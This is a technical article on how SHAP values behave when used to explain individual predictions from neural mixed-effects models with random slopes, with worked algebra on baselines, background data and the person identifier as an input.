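# SHAP values as individual-level explanations of neural networks with random slopes

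## Random slopes, SHAP values and what "reliable" can mean

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose parameters a computer learns from data. In a neural mixed-effects model, some of those parameters are the same for everybody and others are specific to one person. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single prediction among its inputs. Researchers in health and psychology fit neural mixed-effects models to repeated measurements, such as diaries, phone sensors or clinic visits, and some then compute SHAP values to judge which inputs matter for a particular patient or participant. Whether those values can be trusted depends on the model, how the analyst sets up SHAP, and what the reader takes the values to mean.

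Suppose a group of people rate their mood from 0 to 10 every evening and report how long they slept the night before. For most of them, longer sleep goes with a better mood. For some it makes no difference, and for a few it is a sign of a bad period. Wörtwein, Auerbach and colleagues (2023) give a similar example with days of the week in *Neural Mixed Effects for Nonlinear Personalized Predictions*. Most people are happier at weekends, but one person's mood rises on the day of a regular evening with friends, while another's drops on the day of a stressful meeting. If both fall on the same weekday, the effects cancel out, and a model that learns only the average misses both. Datasets of this kind are often small. The smartphone dataset that Wörtwein and colleagues used to predict daily mood has 2,122 ratings from 38 people, or about 56 each.

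### The model

Statisticians have long handled such data with the linear mixed model. For the mood diary it reads

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + b_{0i} + b_{1i}\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$y_{ij}$ is the mood of person $i$ on day $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of hours that person slept. Everyone shares the intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, which are called fixed effects. The random intercept $b_{0i}$ shifts all of person $i$'s predictions up or down by a constant. The random slope $b_{1i}$ changes how strongly sleep affects that person's predictions, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained on that day. Suppose $\beta_1$ is 0.3 points per hour and two participants, Ana and Ben, have random slopes of 0.2 and −0.4. For each extra hour of sleep, Ana's predicted mood rises by 0.5 points and Ben's falls by 0.1.

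The effects are called "random" because the model assumes that every person's pair $(b_{0i}, b_{1i})$ comes from one normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $D$, which describes how much intercepts and slopes vary between people and whether the two are correlated. The analyst estimates $D$ from everybody's data, then predicts each person's pair from $D$ and that person's own daily data. In *Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, Simchoni and Rosset (2022) extend the standard method for this prediction, the best linear unbiased predictor, to neural networks. This predictor pulls each person's values towards zero, most strongly for people with few or noisy observations, an effect called shrinkage.

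Individual slopes can vary by more than the size of the average slope. In *Predicting Parkinson's Disease Progression Using Statistical and Neural Mixed Effects Models*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear mixed model to 5,875 voice recordings from 42 patients with early-stage disease, with the logarithm of a symptom score as the outcome. The average slope over time was 0.036, and the patients' slopes had a standard deviation of 0.085. If the slopes are normally distributed, roughly one patient in three would have a slope below zero, meaning that they improve while the average patient gets worse.

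The neural version replaces the straight line that everyone shares with a network:

$$g(\mu_{ij}) = f(x_{ij}) + z_{ij}^{\top} b_i$$

Now $x_{ij}$ stands for all the inputs of person $i$ on day $j$, such as sleep, exercise and weekday, and $\mu_{ij}$ is the expected outcome for that person on that day. The network $f$ is shared by everyone. The vector $b_i$ contains the person's random effects, and $z_{ij}$ contains the values they multiply. With $z_{ij} = (1, \text{sleep}_{ij})$, the last term is again a random intercept plus a random slope for sleep. The link function $g$ connects the sum to the scale of the outcome. For a mood score it can leave $\mu_{ij}$ unchanged, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$. Mandel, Ghosh and Barnett (2023) proposed a model of this form in *Neural networks for clustered and longitudinal data using mixed effects models*.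 In *Implementing neural network mixed-effects models in Template Model Builder (TMB)*, Zheng, Cheung and colleagues (2026) write $g$ for the inverse of the link, so their equation has $\mu$ alone on the left.

A paper on neural mixed-effects models may not include random slopes. Both worked examples in Zheng and colleagues' paper have only random intercepts. Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2026), in *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models*, define random slopes but focus on the case where $z_{ij}$ is identical for every observation in a group. If each group is one person's diary, the personal term is the same every day, so it cannot represent how that person's response to sleep differs from other people's. Good results for such models are therefore weak evidence about individual slopes.

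### Where the personal parameters sit

Random slopes can act directly on the raw inputs, as in the equation above. Nguyen, Treacher and Montillo (2023), in *Adversarially-Regularized Mixed Effects Deep Learning (ARMED) Models Improve Interpretability, Performance, and Generalization*, used this placement in a model that predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 24 months. Their clusters were 20 study sites instead of persons, but the mathematics is the same. They wanted each slope to describe one named input, for example to show that a certain cognitive score counts for more at one site than elsewhere. Even with this placement, the slope is a deviation from $f$, which can be a curve. If it is, one more hour of sleep changes Ana's prediction by the local steepness of $f$ plus $b_{1i}$, and the steepness differs between her fifth hour and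 her ninth.

A second possibility is the last hidden layer, the final set of intermediate numbers that the network computes before its output. Call these numbers $h(x_{ij})$. The prediction is then

$$g(\mu_{ij}) = (\beta + u_i)^{\top} h(x_{ij})$$

where $\beta$ holds the shared weights and $u_i$ the personal deviations from them. Each element of $h$ is a learned mixture of sleep, exercise and weekday. Ana's personal weights attach to the mixtures, so the effect of an hour's sleep on her prediction runs through all of them at once and changes with her other inputs. No single parameter is her slope for sleep. Wörtwein and colleagues call this arrangement a linear mixed-effects model on top of a neural network, and they found it in all the earlier combinations that they reviewed for mood and mental-health tasks.

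Their own model allows personal parameters in any layer the designer chooses. Person $i$'s prediction is $f(x_{ij};\, \bar\theta + \theta_i)$, where $\bar\theta$ contains the shared weights of the whole network and $\theta_i$ contains the person's adjustments to them. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\theta_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\theta_i$, which grows as the adjustments move away from zero. Here $\Sigma$ has the same role as $D$ in the linear model. If every weight can be adjusted, each person has their own version of the network, tied to the others only by the penalty.

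A program's vocabulary may not show which placement it uses. In the software package that *TabMixNN* (Akdemir, 2025) presents, the user types a formula such as `Reaction ~ Days + (Days | Subject)`, as in classical software for linear mixed models. The package then represents each subject's "slope" by a list of numbers (16 by default in the benchmarks), multiplies the list by the number of days, adds the result to the encoded inputs and passes the sum through the hidden layers. The output therefore need not be a straight-line function of days for any subject.

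When the slopes act on raw inputs, an analyst can compare a SHAP value with the parameter it should reflect. The other two arrangements, for which people most want SHAP, have no such parameter. The only way to check a SHAP value against the model is then to change the input, run the network again and see how the prediction changes.

### SHAP values

The idea comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players according to what each contributes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to predictions in 2010, with inputs as players and the prediction as winnings, but wide use began when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its name and published software for it. For a model with a set $F$ of $M$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $k$ is

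$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other inputs, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The value function $v(S)$ defines what counts as the model's prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that prediction when input $k$ becomes known as well. The fractions weight these changes so that $\phi_k$ is their average over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

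With two inputs the calculation fits on a few lines. Let Ana's fitted model use hours of sleep, $s$, and whether she went for a walk, $w$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let it be $2 + 0.5s + 0.5w(s-6)$. Her diary has four days: a six-hour and an eight-hour night without a walk, and one of each with a walk. The model predicts 5 and 6 for the days without a walk, and 5 and 7 for the days with one. The task is to explain the 7, which belongs to the day with eight hours and a walk. For an unknown input, the value function here puts in the values from each of the four days in turn and averages the predictions:

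| What is known about the day | $v$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.75 |
| Eight hours of sleep | 6.5 |
| A walk | 6 |
| Both | 7 |

If sleep becomes known first, it raises the prediction from 5.75 to 6.5, a gain of 0.75. If it becomes known after the walk, it raises the prediction from 6 to 7, a gain of 1. Sleep's SHAP value is the average of these gains, 0.875. For the walk, the two gains are 0.25 and 0.5, so its SHAP value is 0.375. The two SHAP values add up to 1.25, the difference between the baseline of 5.75 and the prediction of 7.

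The shares add up, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that an absent input gets a share of zero, and that an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They prove that only the Shapley formula satisfies all three properties. This theorem holds for a given value function and does not determine which one to use, so it is not a reason to trust SHAP values in general, though it is often taken as one. Two analysts who choose different value functions can both satisfy the three properties and report different SHAP values for the same model and the same day.

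The choice of value function is mainly a choice of how to fill in the unknown inputs. Interventional SHAP, which Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, call marginal, fills them in without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S^{*},\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is whatever function the analyst wants to explain, $x_S^{*}$ are the known values for the day in question, and the unknown inputs $X_{\bar S}$ take the values they have across the data as a whole. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones:

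$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S^{*}\bigr]$$

Suppose Ana's four days had instead been two short nights without a walk and two long nights with one. Given only that she slept eight hours, interventional SHAP would still average over walking and not walking, which gives 6.5. Conditional SHAP would give 7, because she always walks after a long night. The interventional average includes a long night without a walk, which does not occur in her diary. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent.

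Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula but assumed independent inputs to make it computable. Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's estimation method therefore computes interventional SHAP, as does almost all later software. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without further detail has most likely used this version. Conditional SHAP takes more work because the analyst has to estimate how the inputs depend on one another. The shapr package does this either by sampling plausible values for the unknown inputs or by training a regression that predicts the model's output from the known ones.

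The background data are the observations that supply the missing values, and they also set the baseline. With repeated measurements, the analyst must decide whose observations to use. If they are Ana's own days, each SHAP value compares today with her usual day. If they are everybody's days, it compares her with the group. A person who usually sleeps less than the group will then get a negative SHAP value for sleep even when she sleeps her usual amount, provided sleep has a positive slope in her model.

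A related decision is which function to explain. To find unusual observations, Jones, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models*, compute "mixed-effects SHAP values" on the shared part alone and treat the random intercept as a residual. In a model without random slopes, this loses no information about individual inputs. In the mood model, it would remove the differences in slope, so Ana and Ben would receive identical attributions for identical days.

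Exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so most analysts approximate. KernelSHAP computes $v(S)$ for a sample of subsets and estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression, whose weights are chosen so that including every subset would give the exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP, which works only on neural networks, passes contributions backwards from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, and replaces each nonlinear step with a linear rule. Both methods need background data, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes for the standard software. KernelSHAP's error shrinks as it samples more subsets, but DeepSHAP has no comparable setting for reducing the error that its linear rules introduce.

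### Three questions about one number

Akdemir's demonstration of TabMixNN is a good example of how researchers read these values. The data come from an experiment that recorded 180 reaction times from 18 people over ten days of sleep deprivation. Akdemir fitted a model with a random intercept and a random slope for days, computed the SHAP value of days for each measurement, plotted the values for each person and drew a line through each plot. Akdemir reads a rising line as a sign that the person's reactions suffer more from lost sleep, and a flat or falling line as a sign of resilience. This interpretation contains three separate claims.

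An attribution is faithful to the fitted model if it correctly describes what the model computes, even if the model's prediction for the person is wrong. In principle, a computer can check this without any new data. An attribution can fail here because an approximation such as DeepSHAP is too coarse, because the analyst explained the shared part of the model when the reader wanted the personal prediction explained, or because the value function defines a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind. Faithfulness may be all that someone looking for errors in a model needs.

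A SHAP value can describe the fitted model accurately and still be wrong about a person, because the model's slope for that person may be wrong. In the sleep-deprivation data, each person's slope rests on ten measurements. In the mood study, suppose Ben kept his diary for only a week. Shrinkage then leaves his fitted slope near the shared value of 0.3, although his true slope is slightly negative. A SHAP value that is perfectly faithful to the model will wrongly indicate that a long night's sleep improves his mood. When Akdemir added random slopes to random intercepts, the typical prediction error on the sleep-deprivation data fell from about 42 to 35. This is good evidence that people differ, but an average over 18 people can improve while several of the individual slopes are badly off.

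The shared part can be wrong about individuals too, because the within-person association, across one person's days, can run in the opposite direction to the between-person association, across people's averages. People who sleep long on average may be the ones with depression and low mood, while each of them still feels better after a longer night than after a shorter one. Nguyen and colleagues cite this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, as a reason to separate shared from cluster-specific effects. A network that learns $f$ from raw hours of sleep learns from both kinds of variation mixed together.

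The model has no personal slope to explain for a newcomer who contributed no training data. Slavutsky and colleagues show that the best prediction for a new group uses only the shared part of the model, for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which known clusters the newcomer resembles, then blend those clusters' random effects. With either method, SHAP values still differ between newcomers because their inputs differ, and a reader can easily mistake these differences for information about how each one responds.

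One meaning of "reliable" is that an attribution predicts what would happen if the person changed the input. A doctor who relies on an attribution to tell Ana to go to bed earlier needs it to be reliable in this sense. Diary data alone cannot establish that, however good the model is. If stress at work both shortens Ana's nights and worsens her mood the next day, the model may predict her mood accurately from her sleep, and SHAP values may correctly describe how the model uses sleep, but an extra hour in bed may still do nothing for her. The name "interventional" can mislead here, because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not Ana's sleep. Jullum and colleagues' software offers causal Shapley values, but users must supply the causal information themselves. The sleep-deprivation experiment gives better causal evidence than a diary because the researchers imposed the loss of sleep.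 However, everyone went through the days in the same order, so the count of days also measures practice at the task, and a flat line in Akdemir's plot could belong to a person who tired badly and learned quickly.

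## Algebra: what SHAP reports when a slope differs between people

An analyst who computes SHAP values for a model with random slopes must choose which function to explain, whether to treat the person as an input, and whose days to use as background data. These choices can change both the sign and the size of an attribution, as a hand calculation with one input and a straight line shows.

Suppose the shared slope $\beta$ in a mood diary study is 0.5 points per hour of sleep. One participant, Carla, has a random slope $b_i$ of −0.8, so her own slope is −0.3 and the model predicts a slightly worse mood for her after a longer night. We want to explain her prediction for a night of eight hours. The mean over all participants, $\bar x$, is six hours, and Carla's own mean, $\bar x_i$, is 7.5. The part of her prediction that depends on sleep is $(\beta + b_i)x$, or −2.4 points. The full model adds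 an intercept, which keeps her predicted mood on the scale from 0 to 10. A shared intercept is also in the baseline, so it doesn't affect any SHAP value. We assume that the random slopes average zero and are unrelated to how long people sleep, and we use interventional SHAP for all the values below.

### Four attributions for one night

If sleep is the only input, its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. Explaining only the shared part, $\beta x$, gives $\beta(x - \bar x)$, which is 0.5 × 2 = +1.0. Explaining Carla's own prediction, with her random slope held fixed and only the hours of sleep replaced, gives $(\beta + b_i)(x - \bar x)$, which is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. If the background data are Carla's own days instead of everybody's, the baseline moves to her own mean and the SHAP value becomes $(\beta + b_i)(x - \bar x_i)$, which is −0.3 × 0.5 =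 −0.15.

In the remaining set-up, the second input is the person identifier, the column that records whose diary a row comes from. When the identifier is unknown, the value function averages over all participants and their random slopes.

| Known inputs | $v$ | Value for Carla's night |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\beta\bar x$ | 3.0 |
| Sleep | $\beta x$ | 4.0 |
| Person | $(\beta + b_i)\bar x$ | −1.8 |
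| Both | $(\beta + b_i)x$ | −2.4 |

If sleep becomes known before the person, it raises the prediction by 1.0. If it becomes known after the person, it lowers the prediction by 0.6. Its SHAP value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_{\text{sleep}} = \tfrac12\,\beta(x-\bar x) + \tfrac12\,(\beta+b_i)(x-\bar x) = \left(\beta+\tfrac{b_i}{2}\right)(x-\bar x) = +0.2$$

The identifier lowers the prediction by 4.8 if it becomes known first and by 6.4 if it becomes known second:

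$$\phi_{\text{person}} = \tfrac12\, b_i\bar x + \tfrac12\, b_i x = \frac{b_i(x+\bar x)}{2} = -5.6$$

The next table adds two shorter nights for comparison.

| Set-up | Attribution to sleep | 8 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | $\beta(x-\bar x)$ | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Person held fixed | $(\beta+b_i)(x-\bar x)$ | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Identifier as an input | $(\beta+b_i/2)(x-\bar x)$ | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
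| Own days as background | $(\beta+b_i)(x-\bar x_i)$ | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.45 |

Every number in the table is a correct Shapley value for the fitted model, or for a stated part of it. For the eight-hour night, two analysts would tell Carla that her long sleep raised her predicted mood, and two would tell her that it lowered her predicted mood. For a seven-hour night, the two set-ups that use her full slope give opposite signs, because seven hours is long for the group but short for Carla.

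### The person as an input

The half in $\beta + b_i/2$ comes from the form of the term $b_i x$, which multiplies a number that depends only on the person by a number that depends only on the night. A random slope is therefore an interaction between a person and an input, meaning that the effect of an hour's sleep depends on who slept.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) prove the general rule in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*. They split a prediction function into a constant, a component for each input alone, a component for each pair, and so on. An input's interventional SHAP value is its own component, plus half of every pair component it belongs to, plus a third of every triple. Carla's prediction is 5.4 points below the baseline of 3.0. This difference is the sum of the components for sleep alone (+1.0), the person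 alone (−4.8), and the pair (−1.6). The first three set-ups in the table differ only in how much of the −1.6 they assign to sleep. Sleep gets none of it if we explain the shared part, half if we add the identifier, and all of it if we hold the person fixed.

An equal split is reasonable when two ordinary inputs interact and nobody can say which one the joint effect belongs to, but few readers want it for a random slope. Someone who asks how sleep affects Carla's prediction wants all of the −1.6 counted with sleep, because Carla's identity is fixed. An analyst who keeps the identifier as an input can still recover that answer by computing interaction values separately. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression, tree ensembles and Shapley values* (2025) describes this calculation for ordinary inputs: subtracting the interaction Shapley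 values from an input's total leaves its main effect. For Carla, the result would be +1.0 for sleep and −1.6 for the pair, which add up to the −0.6 of the person-fixed set-up.

The factor of one half remains when the model has more inputs. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) proves this for linear regressions with any number of inputs and all their two-way interactions. Each pair contributes separately to a SHAP value, so adding exercise or weekday to the mood model leaves sleep's share unchanged unless they interact with sleep. Substituting $b_i$ for one of the inputs gives the same expressions as above and shows that, if random slopes and sleep are correlated, both shares fall by half the covariance between random slopes and sleep. If people who sleep longer tend to have lower slopes, with a covariance of −0.2, Carla's attribution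 for sleep rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the identifier's from −5.6 to −5.5.

The identifier's share is hard to interpret on its own because it combines the whole random intercept with a term of the form $b_i(x+\bar x)/2$ for every input with a random slope. Suppose Carla also has a random intercept of +4.8, which would put her prediction after a six-hour night exactly at the group's average. The identifier's share would then shrink from −5.6 to −0.8, though her slope has not changed. The size of the share therefore does not show whether someone responds unusually to any input.

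Software often stores the identifier as a set of yes-or-no columns, one per participant. If SHAP treats these columns as separate inputs, it creates rows that belong to two people at once, or to nobody. This does no harm in a linear regression, because *Linked shrinkage* proves that the columns' SHAP values can be added up and that the SHAP values of the other inputs stay the same. But a network with hidden layers is not trained on such rows, and its output for them can be arbitrary. The analyst should switch all the columns together, as a single input.

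These details affect how to read Akdemir's sleep-deprivation plots, which show a line through each person's SHAP values for days. In a linear model, the line for person $i$ would have slope $\beta$ if the values came from the shared part, $\beta + b_i/2$ if the person counted as an input, and $\beta + b_i$ if the analyst held the person fixed. Everyone in the experiment went through the same ten days, so values from the shared part would give everyone the same line. Akdemir's lines differ, so they did not come from the shared part, but Akdemir does not specify which of the other two set-ups produced them. The software used in the paper, TabMixNN, returns one set of SHAP values for the features and another for the random effects of each group, which may mean that the random effects count as a separate input.

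If so, the plots understate how much people differ. The gap between two people's lines would be half the gap between their slopes, and the spread of the lines, which Akdemir takes as a measure of the random-slope variance, would give a quarter of the true variance. People would still be ranked correctly from most to least affected. But reading a flat or falling line as resilience would no longer work, because the halved deviation can leave a line rising when the person's slope is negative. In the Parkinson's data of Tong and colleagues, roughly a third of patients would have a negative $\beta + b_i$ but only about 20% would have a negative $\beta + b_i/2$, so roughly one patient in seven would get a line that rises even though their slope is negative.

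Software that reports separate values for the shared and random parts can divide the prediction in yet another way. If it treats the product $b_i x$ as one "random-effects contribution", Carla's night splits into +1.0 for sleep and −6.4 for the random part. The random part would be −5.6 if her identity were the input. In both versions, the share labelled "random" includes some of the effect of that night's sleep, so a reader who looks only at the "sleep" share gets the wrong sign for sleep's effect on Carla.

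### Explaining only the shared part

In October 2026, Jones and colleagues published "mixed-effects SHAP values", which belong in the first row of the table. They expect the method to extend to random slopes but leave this to future work. The extension would need more than a new formula for the residuals. The method flags observations that combine unusual SHAP values with a large residual. If a model with only random intercepts were fitted to Carla's diary, her intercept would absorb roughly −0.8 × 7.5 = −6.0, the effect of her slope's deviation on an average 7.5-hour night. On an eight-hour night, the remaining −0.4 would go into the residual. The further a night ran past 7.5 hours, the more it would look like an outlier, even if it followed her normal pattern exactly.

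Their analysis of the 2022 PISA school tests also shows that the split between the shared and group-specific parts depends on the choice of inputs. They first predicted the mathematics scores of 13,726 students in 352 schools from socio-economic status alone. The schools' random intercepts fell into two clusters, one for Singapore and one for the Philippines, and the SHAP values did not include the gap between the countries. When Jones and colleagues added country and several other inputs to the shared part, SHAP could attribute the gap.

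Attributions from the shared part also depend on the assumption that the random slopes average zero. *NPBoost* (2026) presents a model that adds a random function for each group to a shared set of decision trees, without requiring these functions to average zero. The paper therefore treats the division as useful for prediction but does not treat the two parts as separately identifiable. In the diary, a shared slope of 0.5 with random slopes that average zero predicts exactly the same moods as a shared slope of 0.2 with random slopes that average 0.3. Carla's slope is −0.3 in both versions, but the attribution from the shared part falls from +1.0 in the first to +0.4 in the second. The other three set-ups give the same values in both versions because they depend only on the complete predictions.

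TabMixNN has an option that forces the random effects of all groups to sum to zero where they enter the network, before the hidden layers. A nonlinear function of values that average zero does not generally average zero, so even with this option the shared part of the network need not describe the average person.

### A slope times a distance

Every attribution in the table is a slope multiplied by the input's distance from a baseline, so it is zero when the input equals the baseline, however steep the slope. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For a person of average height and weight, the attributions for both inputs are zero against an average baseline, although neither coefficient is zero. A SHAP value near zero may mean that the input has little effect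 on this person's predictions, or only that the input was close to the baseline that day.

In a linear model with the person held fixed, dividing the SHAP value by the input's distance from the baseline recovers the slope. A value of −0.6 at a distance of two hours gives −0.3 per hour. The division fails when the distance is close to zero, and a curved model has no single slope to recover. Averaging over many days does not separate the slope from the distance. Researchers often measure an input's importance by its mean absolute SHAP value, which in this model is the size of the slope times the average distance from the baseline. If all Carla's nights are longer than six hours, her average distance is 1.5 hours and her mean absolute value for sleep is 0.45. Another participant, Dev, has a slope of only 0.2, but he sleeps so irregularly that his nights are on average three hours from the baseline,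 which gives him a value of 0.6. By this measure sleep matters more for Dev, although an extra hour changes Carla's prediction 1.5 times as much as his.

Similarly, the sleep-deprivation experiment ran from day 0 to day 9, with a mean of 4.5. Akdemir charts single predictions for days 0, 5 and 9 and describes the contributions as growing over that period. Against a background of all ten days, a straight-line model would give day 0 and day 9 contributions of equal size and opposite sign, and day 5 almost none. The small value on day 5 would reflect its position in the middle of the experiment and would not mean that five days of lost sleep are harmless. Because everyone in this dataset has the same days, the group's days and the person's own days make the same background, and the second and fourth rows of the table coincide, which is not guaranteed in a diary study.

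When the two means differ, the person-fixed attribution has a within-person and a between-person part:

$$(\beta+b_i)(x-\bar x) = (\beta+b_i)(x-\bar x_i) + (\beta+b_i)(\bar x_i-\bar x)$$

Carla's −0.6 is the sum of −0.15 for sleeping half an hour longer than usual and −0.45 for usually sleeping an hour and a half longer than the group. The −0.45 is the same every day and comes from applying a slope estimated from her day-to-day variation to a difference between people. If she never sleeps as little as six hours, her diary contains no evidence about the −0.45. For feedback on a particular day, her own days are usually the better background. But that background cannot reveal a habit, so someone who sleeps badly every night will get small attributions for sleep throughout.

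### Choosing the background data

No baseline is neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a natural reference point, and that moving the baseline from zero to the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. Zero is an especially poor choice when it depends only on how a variable was coded. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a man's gender has an attribution of zero if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. In linear models, using the mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy.

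Most software uses many background observations instead of one. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the resulting SHAP value is the average of the values computed against each observation. Carla's −0.6 is therefore an average of comparisons that can differ widely. Her sleep gets −1.2 when compared with somebody's four-hour night and +0.3 when compared with a nine-hour night.

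The software averages over rows, so people with longer diaries count for more. Suppose one participant kept the diary for 90 days and slept eight hours on average, while nine others kept it for ten days each and averaged six. The mean over rows is seven hours and the mean over people is 6.2. With the person held fixed, Carla's attribution is −0.3 relative to the mean over rows and −0.54 relative to the mean over people. An analyst who wants to compare her with the typical participant has to draw the same number of days from everyone.

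To save time, analysts often replace the background rows with a few cluster centres. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that the background distribution is part of what defines a SHAP value, so values computed from cluster centres do not necessarily approximate those from the full data. With repeated measurements, a centre may also blend rows from several participants, and if the participant identifier is an input, the blended row does not correspond to any real participant.

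*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to match the contrast that the user wants explained. The background can also be something between a person's own days and everybody's. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) clusters the training data on a few features and uses one cluster as the baseline. For a patient, that cluster could be other patients of similar age and diagnosis.

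*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) introduces Neighbourhood SHAP, which weights each background observation by its similarity to the one being explained. A typical weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two observations and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary SHAP values. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the observation is compared only with copies of itself, so all attributions go to zero. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction in the neighbourhood.

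One of their examples explains a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a hot day, with a normalised temperature of 0.82 against a median of 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution, because people rent more bicycles on warm days than on cold ones. With a narrow neighbourhood, the attribution turns negative, because the extra heat lowers the prediction compared with other hot days. The raw data weakly support this. The correlation between temperature and daily rentals is +0.47 over all days and −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this one.

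The reversal is informative because the model's response to temperature is curved. In a straight-line model, the sign can change while the slope stays the same. Carla's slope is −0.3, so her attribution for an eight-hour night is −0.03 if the neighbours of that night average 7.9 hours and +0.03 if they average 8.1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also warn that results become more variable where data are sparse, as they are in most individual diaries, and that distances can mislead when there are many inputs. They advise plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which requires no further runs of the model because only the weights change. For a mixed-effects model, the definition of distance must also cover the distance between two people. Using only Carla's own days is the extreme case in which every other person is infinitely far away.

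The same paper proposes Smoothed SHAP, which keeps the background unchanged and averages the SHAP values of similar observations. It suits inputs that people report inaccurately, such as hours of sleep. In an income dataset, the SHAP value for a 42-year-old's age changed from positive to negative after averaging over similar people, a sign that the original value was unstable.

### Slopes on hidden features

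When personal weights apply to the last hidden layer, the prediction is $(\beta + u_i)^{\top}h(x)$, and the straight-line formulas no longer apply to the inputs. One part of the algebra survives. Shapley values are additive: the value for a sum of two functions is the sum of their values. With the person held fixed and the outcome on an unchanged scale, the attribution of input $k$ is therefore

$$\phi_k = \sum_m (\beta_m + u_{im})\,\phi_k(h_m)$$

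where $\phi_k(h_m)$ is the SHAP value of input $k$ for hidden feature $m$. The hidden features are the same function for everyone. Given a common background, people with identical inputs differ only in how they weight the same set of hidden attributions, so an analyst can compute the set once and reweight it for each person.

Suppose a network has learned two hidden features from sleep: the shortfall below seven hours and the excess above seven hours. Carla's weights on them are −0.5 and −0.3, so each extra hour of sleep raises her predicted mood by 0.5 up to seven hours and lowers it by 0.3 after that. Let the background be one five-hour night and one eight-hour night. For an eight-hour night, the shortfall is one hour less than its background average and contributes +0.5, while the excess is half an hour more than its average and contributes −0.15. The attribution for sleep is +0.35 because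 Carla's predicted mood is higher after eight hours of sleep than its average over the two background nights. Another hour of sleep would still lower the prediction, which is already lower at eight hours than at seven.

If the identifier is also an input, the halving rule holds only for effects that involve a single input besides the identifier. When a hidden feature combines sleep and exercise, the personal part of their joint effect is an interaction among sleep, exercise and the identifier, and by Hiabu and colleagues' rule each gets a third of it. SHAP therefore dilutes a person's deviation by different amounts for different effects, and no simple correction restores it.

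In a network like that of Wörtwein and colleagues, where personal parameters can enter any layer, the shared part no longer represents the average prediction either. Suppose a hidden unit computes the hours of sleep beyond a threshold, which is seven in the shared network and six and eight for two participants. After a seven-hour night, the shared network computes 0, while the two personal versions compute 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Attributions from the shared network therefore describe a person with average parameters, whose predictions may not match the average prediction for any night. To estimate a personal slope separately from the input's distance from its baseline, the analyst can change the input slightly and run the network again. TabMixNN offers a version of this for the shared part, using a linear approximation around the average inputs. Akdemir recommends it only for networks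 that are close to linear.

Behrens, Nolde and colleagues (2026) combine SHAP with group-specific slopes on hidden features in *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*. They ask why prognostic models differ between hospitals, which may be because the hospitals treat different kinds of patients (case-mix) or because similar patients need different models in different places (context). The data come from a trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with 300 observations from two centres. A neural encoder compresses 38 measurements into six hidden coordinates, and regressions at each centre relate these coordinates to a later disease burden score.

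Behrens and colleagues compute SHAP values for the encoder, so they explain a hidden coordinate, not the predicted score. They multiply each measurement's SHAP value by the difference between the two centres' slopes on that coordinate. For the three leading coordinates, these differences are −3.44, +2.25 and +1.53. The products suggest which measurements account for the disagreement between centres. As a rough check, they compare the five leading measurements on each of the three coordinates with the ten whose coefficients differ most between ordinary regressions at the two centres. Seven of the 15 entries match, covering five distinct measurements. They call this partial agreement, not validation, because both analyses use the same patients.

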